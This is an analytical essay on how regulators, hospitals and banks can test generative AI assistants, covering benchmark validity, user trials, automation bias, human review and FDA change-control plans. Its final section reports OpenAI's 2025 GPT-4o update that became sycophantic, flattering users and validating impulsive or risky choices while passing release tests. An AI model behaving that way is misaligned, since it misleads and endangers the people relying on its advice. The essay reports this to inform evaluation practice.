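Language models have something like general ability. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. A broad exam is therefore a sensible way to choose between models. Its results are weaker evidence for approving one, because a model can outscore the others on every average and still be dangerous on a particular topic.

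General ability also predicts safety only loosely. The first version of *First, do NOHARM* reported correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 between models' safety on real consultation cases and their scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge. Squaring those figures suggests that the test scores account for roughly 40% of the variation in safety between models. On this evidence, the FDA's list looks better than an ordinary licensing exam because three of its elements test safety directly.

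The hospital can't make up for this with knowledge of the model's training, because the developer keeps most of the details secret. Even full disclosure might not help much, because nobody can yet predict from a training set which skills will occur together. People have centuries of experience to draw on when they make that prediction about a medical student.

### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to

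The FDA's elements name abilities, and someone has to turn each one into test questions. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to. A test of "communication" that gives long answers higher scores has poor construct validity if patients understand short ones better.

For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract abilities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from chance.

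Many benchmarks also reused existing questions because they were convenient. Bean and colleagues gave the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score shows little about how it handles harder numbers. Tests of clinical knowledge could have the same problem, because licensing questions list the relevant facts, while patients leave some out.

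*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies of language models in healthcare. Nearly half of the studies tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions, while only 5% used data from real patient care.

A separate experiment, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether high exam scores reflect medical reasoning. It used multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that worked out the diagnosis should choose the new option, while one that had learned which answers usually go with which symptoms might pick a familiar wrong one. After a clinician checked that the altered questions still made sense,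 68 remained.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points, OpenAI's o3-mini lost 16, GPT-4o lost 37 and Llama 3.3 lost 38. The drops are too large to ignore, but they don't prove that the models were only matching patterns. "None of the other answers" makes a question harder for people too, because they must be sure that every other option is wrong. Without doctors' scores on the same altered questions, it is hard to know how much a competent reasoner's score would drop. The sample was also small, and DeepSeek-R1's loss comes to six questions.

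The two models whose scores fell least were the two trained to reason at length before answering. Most leading models are now trained this way, so current models may well do better on this test. The format of a test still affects them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did worse on an asthma emergency when it had to answer by picking a letter. Multiple-choice scores can therefore understate a model's competence as well as overstate it.

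The best evidence for an exam would be that its scores predict performance in use. Suppose ten hospital assistants score between 85% and 97% on the escalation element, and clinicians then read a sample of each one's real conversations. If the higher-scoring assistants miss fewer emergencies, hospitals have a reason to trust the exam. If scores and misses are unrelated, a pass means very little, even if experts wrote the questions. A hospital with one assistant can't do this study, but the FDA could if makers gave their assistants the same exam and reported comparable results after release.

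### Leaked questions and worn-out tests

Public benchmarks also lose value with age. Innolitics reports that the FDA named three weaknesses in them: contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness.

Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies, get into a model's training data. If 300 of an exam's 1,000 questions have leaked, a model that answers all of those correctly and 80% of the others scores 86%. If the pass mark is 85%, the model passes because of the leak. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect training text from much of the internet, where people post exam questions.

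Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of contamination on math scores in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote about a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but many of the strongest showed little sign of having memorized the old ones. Because the effect varies between models, it makes more sense to check high scores against new questions than to dismiss them all.

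A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing its exact questions, as a school can teach to the test. According to the FDA's summary of its November 2024 advisory meeting, Dr. Badano similarly told the committee that benchmarking allows large-scale comparison but risks overfitting.

Saturation happens when most good models score near the top, so the test no longer separates them. On MedQA, Google's Med-PaLM scored 67% at the end of 2022, and its Med-Gemini scored 91% in the spring of 2024. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians rechecked the questions and judged 7.4% unfit for use because they lacked key information, had a wrong answer in the key, or allowed several reasonable answers. That is about 94 of the test's 1,273 questions. A one-point gap between two models is only 13 questions, and it may reflect only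 which model better guessed the key's mistakes.

A saturated test is still useful as a minimum standard, because a model that fails it has a problem. Harder tests leave more room for improvement, and GPT-5.4 still had plenty on HealthBench Professional in April 2026. But MedQA went from moderately hard to nearly useless for ranking the best models in about a year and a half.

Exam boards for people deal with leaks by keeping questions secret and retiring old ones. They also reuse some questions from earlier exams so that they can adjust for differences in difficulty and keep scores comparable from year to year. Both practices are harder to apply to models. A tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so the hospital or laboratory would want a contract that forbids training on them. The reused questions would be the most likely to leak, and once they leaked, a new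 exam would look harder than it was.

### What the critics of exams leave out

The FDA defends its approach by pointing out that nobody tests clinicians on every case they might meet. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands complete coverage from software, since doctors routinely treat patients whose exact combination of illnesses is new to them. But it only shows that incomplete testing can be good enough. Whether it is good enough for the assistant depends on how much evaluators can infer from the tested cases, and they can infer less about a model than about a doctor.

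*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) says the main appeal of benchmarks is that they allow head-to-head testing of models on the same data at scale. Innolitics thinks the FDA is open to a common exam instead of a separate test set for each company, which would let reviewers compare scores across applications.

A shared test would help a hospital choose between products. If two vendors each report 97% on their own tests, the hospital learns almost nothing about which product is safer, since one vendor may have written easier questions. If both products are tested on the same 1,000 emergencies, and one misses 20 while the other misses 60, the hospital has a good reason to prefer the first. The comparison is still useful if the cases are tidier than real ones and both products would miss more in practice, but not if only one vendor's model was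 trained on the cases.

A common exam would also make every vendor tune its product to the same questions. Its designers would have to keep changing the questions, and they would need funding to do so.

### Who decides the pass mark

Lenz doubts that the competency approach is new. She says benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation". Device engineers verify that a product meets its written requirements and validate that it meets its users' needs. Covington similarly writes that the FDA does not seem to intend a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

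Renaming old steps does little harm, and familiar steps come with standards and experienced reviewers. Lenz's objection that the FDA gave no advice on writing a product's requirements matters more, because those requirements are supposed to determine the pass marks. The ten elements cover which abilities the hospital should test, but not how well the assistant must perform.

Suppose patients have 10,000 conversations with the assistant each month, and 100 describe an emergency. A 95% pass mark for escalation would allow five missed emergencies a month, and a 99% pass mark would allow one. Making the assistant more cautious might reduce the misses from five to one, but if it also wrongly sent patients to the emergency department in 5% of the other 9,900 conversations, there would be 495 needless visits. Testing can't settle which version is better, because the hospital has to decide how many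 needless visits it would accept to catch four more emergencies. Its answer should depend on how well the nurses who now answer these messages perform.

Examiners of doctors can set a pass mark with the Angoff method, in which a panel of experienced doctors pictures a barely competent candidate and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average of their estimates. The method works because the panel has met many barely competent trainees and knows roughly what they can do. Nobody has a comparable picture of a barely competent AI assistant, which might know every drug interaction in the textbook but overlook a patient's chest pain.

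A single average could hide a dangerous weakness, as a rubric's total can, so each element that matters to safety would need its own pass mark.

Official acceptance criteria may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products. If that happens again, the first acceptance criteria will appear in individual clearances, and the public record may be as thin as it is for UpDoc.

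### What the commenters asked for

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent the FDA their views.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, rejects the idea of licensing AI. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI", and the AMA has separately distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The AMA has an obvious interest in keeping competitors out of its members' profession, but it also has a reasonable point about accountability, since a patient can sue a doctor and a board can question one.

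However, the AMA has not rejected the idea behind competency testing. It asked for risk-based oversight of generative AI devices, and its framework for agents requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). This is close to what Freyer and colleagues want, except that they would also license the AI.

Before the discussion paper appeared, the device makers' trade group AdvaMed had argued that existing requirements were enough, because makers already have to show how they control variation in a product's output. It made this argument after the FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting, in comments carried by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. AdvaMed did not explain how much variation was too much, which left the pass mark undefined.

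The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency". It wants the FDA to test performance on specific tasks under a stated intended use, and to develop the standards with industry and standards bodies instead of alone. Its examples of tasks include gathering relevant information from a patient, recognizing when to escalate, and responding as new information emerges. These are nearly the same as elements on the FDA's list, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. But the Chamber is right about the word, because calling an assistant "competent" encourages a hospital to assume that it can also do things nobody tested. Saying that it "passed these tests for this use" avoids that implication. The drawback of the Chamber's approach is that the hospital must again list tasks, and patients will keep using the assistant for tasks that aren't on the list.

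Healthcare providers were more concerned with who does the testing. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong when a hospital uses a product as sold, but it works less well when the hospital set up the assistant itself. Under the FDA's idea, the exam applies to the finished product, which in that case is the version the hospital set up.

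## Testing the system with the people who use it

An assistant can pass an exam and still fail patients, because examiners choose what to tell it and experts read its answers. In real use, patients decide what to mention and how to act on the reply. Suppose the assistant gives good advice 95% of the time when it has the facts it needs, patients supply those facts in 70% of conversations, and they follow good advice 80% of the time. Only about 53% of conversations then lead to the right action (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80), and an assistant that always gave good advice when it had the facts would raise that only to 56%.

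The older frameworks mostly rely on a skilled person to close this gap. A loan officer can override a credit score, and the exemption for clinical decision support applies only if a professional can check the reasons for the software's recommendations. A patient at home usually can't make that check, and experiments suggest that professionals make it less reliably than the frameworks assume.

### What people achieve with a chatbot

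In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical situations, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. Participants chose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten situations, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

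The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
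| Control group | Better than people using the models (1.76 times the odds) | No significant difference from people using the models |

Some of the loss happened before the models answered. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, people began with only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below what they managed with the full scenario. More was lost when people left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were poor at choosing between them. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

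The drop from 95% to under 35% in naming the condition exaggerates the practical harm, because patients don't need to name their condition to get help. Choosing the right action matters more, and the models alone did that only 56% of the time. The participants were also acting out a written case, so they lacked the fear and physical sensations that might change what a real patient types.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are over two years old and much weaker than today's. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, which would address part of the problem. Doctors depend heavily on such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in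 66 cases.

Some newer evidence suggests that the design of the conversation matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that led patients through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient, and about as safe as the chatbot's. Patients who used the agents were also more likely to say they felt prepared. But all three groups used AI, and patients who feel prepared don't necessarily make better decisions, so the trial doesn't settle whether current models help people choose the right care.

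Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted their results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios. A hospital that tested its assistant only with exams and simulated patients could miss failures that occur when real people use it.

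### An AI check on clinicians in Kenya

The results look better when a model checks a clinician's work. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool, built on GPT-4o, reads the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can still ignore the advice.

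Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Out of every 100 visits, about five or six fewer had a diagnostic error and about seven fewer had a treatment error.

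Penda assigned the tool at random within clinics, so differences between clinics or unusually keen volunteers are unlikely to explain the result. But the study can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the coaching. In the first month, clinicians left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their peers, and the figure fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

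The physicians also judged only what clinicians had written down. The tool encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The study did not show that patients in the AI group recovered better. About a week later, 3.8% of them and 4.3% of the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' behavior was also a poor guide to quality. They were less likely to seek care elsewhere when a physician judged that they had received inappropriate medicine (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine.

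*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which measured patient outcomes more directly. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result establishes a benefit.

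The trial replicated the first study's main finding that clinicians with the tool wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations they cite.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

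Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that tested for this bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases. Half of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's normal advice, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The average score was 84.9% with normal advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

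Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product would probably make fewer errors, which might lead radiologists to trust it even more.

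The effort of correcting an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A hospital makes approval easier than rejection if a nurse can approve an answer with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it.

People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with the American public and military academy students, participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Agweyu and colleagues found something similar in real clinics. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.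 Most of these responses must have been to good advice that the clinician ignored or followed only in part, because poor advice was too rare to account for them.

A reviewer can make an accurate system's answers worse overall. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of them but also spoils 4% of the 950 good answers, which adds 38 errors and leaves 58 instead of 50. A bank or hospital that counts only the mistakes its reviewers catch would wrongly conclude that review was reducing errors.

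Trials of doctors using AI are consistent with this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which physicians working with AI did better than those using conventional resources, but not demonstrably better than the AI alone.

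The benefit can be much larger for people with less expertise. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those using a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized studies of this kind used written cases. Such studies show little about what happens while a doctor is talking to a patient.

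*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. They took this as evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's output, but the notes would also have been indistinguishable if doctors had ignored the output.

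### The FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation

The five forms of clinical confirmation in the FDA's August discussion paper have different blind spots when applied to the hospital's assistant:

| Form | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation, on messages patients sent in the past | Wrong answers to questions that patients really asked nurses | How patients would have replied to the assistant |
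| Shadow deployment, on live messages but with the answers hidden | Delays, software faults and changes in what patients ask | Whether patients would understand or follow the answers |
| Standardized patient interactions, with trained actors | Failure to ask about a tight chest, or advice that worsens over a long conversation | Facts that real patients leave out, and problems nobody scripted |
| Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge real cases | Dangerous advice and missing questions in real conversations | Symptoms the patient never mentioned, and what the patient did next |
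| Prospective study, which follows patients over time | Delayed care and needless emergency visits | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

Innolitics presents these as steps of increasing rigor and patient exposure. For this assistant, however, a later step doesn't always reveal more than an earlier one. Clinicians reading transcripts see real patients' words, but they can't find out how a patient would have answered a better question from the assistant, as they could with an actor.

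Trained actors may still make the assistant look too good, because they know which facts belong to the case. Bean and colleagues' participants had the facts in front of them and often left some out. The hospital could recruit ordinary people, describe situations to them without pointing out the important symptoms, and compare their decisions with those of a group using its nurse phone line. It could do this before any patient relied on the assistant, and it needn't cost much. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, roughly £3,000 in total, though the hospital would also have to pay for staff time and software.

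Shadow deployment raises an ethical problem when the hidden output might have saved someone. Penda ran its tool silently for clinicians in the comparison group. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after a visit in which the tool had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Before starting a shadow run, the hospital should decide whether a nurse will check the hidden output for emergencies. These checks would change some patients' care and make the test less clean, but that seems justified for chest pain.

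According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA doesn't think every device would need a prospective study. For the assistant's advice on chest pain, only a prospective study would show whether patients got help in time. That study would have to be large. Suppose 1 in 100 conversations describes an emergency, and 20% of those patients delay seeking care under the current service. A randomized study with an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10% needs about 400 emergencies, or 40,000 conversations. If the hospital can't run a study that large, it could test how recruited participants decide whether to seek care and monitor real outcomes after launch, though some uncertainty would remain.

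### Human review in banks

Banks also rely on human review. The OCC describes a human in the loop, who approves each action, and a human on the loop, who supervises a running system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. All three can appear in documentation as "human oversight", but they catch different errors.

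Approval at a bank can become a formality, like the pharmacist's hurried renewals. If a proper check takes three minutes, the bank would need more than 14 reviewers, each working seven hours a day, to cover the 2,000 invoices its payment agent handles daily. Two reviewers would have about 25 seconds per invoice. The bank would do better to have them check 280 invoices properly, choosing the largest and hardest to reverse, and use automatic limits for the rest.

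An agent's speed matters more for supervision than the volume of its actions. If an agent makes 40 payments a minute and a supervisor needs 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop it, 600 payments go out before it stops. A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time or the bank can recover the money afterwards. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve already ask about such "kill switches" in routine examinations. Examiners could also ask how many actions the system can take before anyone uses the switch.

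Supervisors often see only the cases that the system flags as unusual, so they depend on it to detect problems. At the hospital, a nurse who takes over only the conversations the assistant flags as urgent won't see a patient whose chest pain it misclassified as indigestion. Reviewers also need information that didn't come from the system. If a loan officer reads only an AI summary of an application, and the summary leaves out a second mortgage, spending more time on the summary won't reveal the omission.

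No fixed number of seconds separates real review from nominal review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reports conflicting earlier findings on the effect of time pressure, which may depend on the task. Approval records don't reliably show the difference either. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread will agree with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time.

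The bank can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some, as the researchers in Pakistan did. It could slip 50 realistic mistakes into a month's queue, with a safeguard to stop any that get through. If reviewers catch 45, their true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The bank should also count the correct outputs they reject. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registered Lahore University of Management Sciences trial with ChatGPT-5.1, is testing whether color-coded confidence signals and information about the model's accuracy make physicians less likely to accept its mistakes. Even if these measures work for physicians, the bank would need to repeat its own test before assuming they work for loan officers.

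### How far a trial result extends

The main methods of older clinical trials, including random assignment, a control group, outcomes chosen in advance and assessors who don't know who received what, are as useful for testing a language model as for testing a drug or a sepsis score. Randomizing clinicians instead of patients is just as useful, because clinicians learn from a tool and apply what they learned to their next patient. During the first Penda study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed about the same among the others.

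Trial results go out of date sooner than trial methods. A drug's molecule stays the same after its trial, but a hospital may have replaced a model by the time its trial is published. Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and published in June 2026. They warned that performance is tied to the model version and described their results as a "temporal benchmark".

The workflow around a model can matter as much as the model's version. Penda's clinicians got little measurable benefit in the first month of the earlier study and considerably more after coaching, though the tool ran on GPT-4o throughout. A clinic that bought the same software but skipped the coaching would have little reason to expect a 13% reduction in treatment errors. The result is even weaker evidence about the hospital's assistant, which advises patients directly, with no clinician to reject its mistakes.

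The reasons for failure in the earlier trials probably apply more widely than the percentages do. People will still leave out symptoms and misread advice when the model is better, though perhaps less often. The hospital can use the earlier trials to decide what to look for, but it needs to test with its own users, instructions and model version to find out how often those failures happen. A result from an earlier version is most reliable when the update doesn't affect the conversation, as with a move to a faster server. If a new model asks different questions or writes longer answers, the hospital should repeat the test with people, even if the new model scores higher when tested without them.

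## Handling updates and checking performance after release

A test result applies to the version tested. The hospital tested its assistant with one foundation model, one set of instructions and one collection of leaflets. If any of these changes, some of the results may no longer hold, and the hospital has to work out which ones. It also needs a way to notice changes it wasn't told about.

### What changes in a deployed system

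A bank's scorecard stays the same until the bank rebuilds it. The hospital's assistant has at least five parts that can change separately, and the hospital fully controls only one of them, the instructions.

| Part | Who can change it | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The developer | The new version reassures people more readily |
| Instructions | The hospital | A request for shorter answers stops the assistant asking about kidney disease |
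| Retrieved documents | The hospital and the leaflets' publishers | A revised leaflet contradicts an older one still in the collection |
| Filters | The hospital and the developer | A stricter filter blocks questions about overdoses |
| Tools | Their suppliers | The drug interaction database renames a field, and every lookup comes back empty |

Performance can also change while all five parts stay the same, because patients start asking different things. Any change in performance over time, whatever its cause, is called drift.

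The FDA is considering how much control each kind of change needs. Arnold & Porter reports that the options in the agency's August discussion paper range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. The agency also asks how a maker should detect changes to a foundation model that belongs to someone else. Covington says the FDA wants comments on mechanisms that include contracts and technical controls.

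*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early and widely read study of vendor changes by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first draft, the model's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always that it wasn't, so the model had changed its habit without losing an ability. The study also counted code as broken when the June version put formatting marks around it. Even without a loss of ability, that formatting change would have broken a company's product if its software ran the code directly.

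### Changes approved in advance

The maker of a medical device must generally return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a product built on a foundation model, that could mean a new application whenever the developer releases an update. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which came out in August of that year. It keeps the three parts that the agency explained in the FDA's 2024 version of the same document:

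1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, all specific enough for the maker to test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks beforehand.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

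Every change must keep the product within its intended use. If an update misses a pass mark and the maker can't resolve the problem, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the update. Departing from the plan can make a device "adulterated and misbranded", and therefore illegal to sell.

This approach suits a narrow model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The plan required the updated version to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the makers checked that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The old targets were still appropriate because the task had not changed.

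A PCCP works only if the maker can foresee its changes and decides when to make them. Even makers who train their own models often can't foresee their changes. The European Union is considering similar plans for medical devices, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. Makers also don't decide when changes happen if a vendor updates the model. A maker can refuse an update that fails its tests only if the vendor still offers the old version, and it can't test an update it doesn't know about. An unannounced update could leave a maker selling a product that the FDA never authorized. The FDA also expects makers to keep test data separate from training data, but a maker can't confirm that separation for a model someone else trained.

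A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) might still cover a change of foundation model if its conditions were strict enough. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a PCCP is not permission for "unrestricted model replacement", which leaves room for restricted replacement. For example, a maker could propose to adopt the developer's next version only if it passed a fixed set of tests, though the plan's value would then depend on the quality of those tests. Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering a similar approach, in which a changed device would be retested on the benchmarks used before its release.

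### UpDoc's change plan

UpDoc's insulin app, which the FDA cleared together with a PCCP, shows what kinds of change fit such a plan easily. In its decision summary, FDA refers to six categories of change but lists only five:

- Default values and definitions, such as the target range for glucose, the maximum dose, or the symptoms that count as low glucose.
- References to newly approved insulin products and their dose ranges.
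- New dosing features, such as adjusting for the carbohydrates in a meal.
- Changes to the interface, including support for Spanish and Mandarin.
- New ways to enter data, such as voice commands or readings from another device.

Under every category, the dosing logic must stay deterministic. The updated software must pass all its regression tests, which repeat earlier checks to make sure a change hasn't broken anything. Readings imported from another source must match manually entered ones exactly, and every unit conversion must be correct.

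Unlike a system that writes free text, an insulin calculator can meet these standards, because each test has one right answer and the software gives it every time. If the hospital's assistant answered each of 500 test questions safely 99.9% of the time, it would pass them all on only 61% of attempts (0.999⁵⁰⁰), even if nobody had changed anything. At 99% per question, it would almost never pass. Rerunning the tests until the assistant passed would only hide the failures.

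A statistical pass mark is more realistic but takes more work. Suppose the old and new versions both fail in 2% of conversations, and the hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that the new one is at most one percentage point worse. It needs about 2,400 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of showing this. At five minutes per conversation, clinicians would spend 200 hours on each version. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce the number of conversations somewhat, but the hospital would still have to repeat the work for each update.

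None of the listed categories covers a new language model. If a language model handles UpDoc's conversations, some of the permitted changes would still depend on it. Translating the app's menus into Mandarin is fairly simple, but the conversation service would also have to recognize symptoms that patients describe in Mandarin. A perfect score on the regression tests would be reassuring only if the tests included many such descriptions. The plan also requires expert review and, depending on the risk, tests with users, either of which might catch a failure to recognize these symptoms.

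### An update that passed its tests

A worse version of a model can pass its developer's own checks. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

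Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, along with safety tests, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

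No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk. Users' approval was misleading because people often like to hear that they are right. The company had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably made the model more agreeable. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together might have made the model sycophantic. The FDA asks makers to consider the combined effect of their changes for this reason. OpenAI did test the combined model, but it had no test that would have shown the problem.

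The hospital's tests might well have missed the sycophancy too, because a sycophantic model could answer a neutral question about ibuprofen correctly. But if a patient wrote that they felt fine and had decided to stop taking their blood pressure tablets, the same model might praise them for listening to their body, which would be dangerous. A test set therefore needs to include patients who state a mistaken opinion and defend it.

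OpenAI could see by Sunday, two days after the release, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to explain even small updates and to block releases over behavior problems, including when the evidence is only qualitative.

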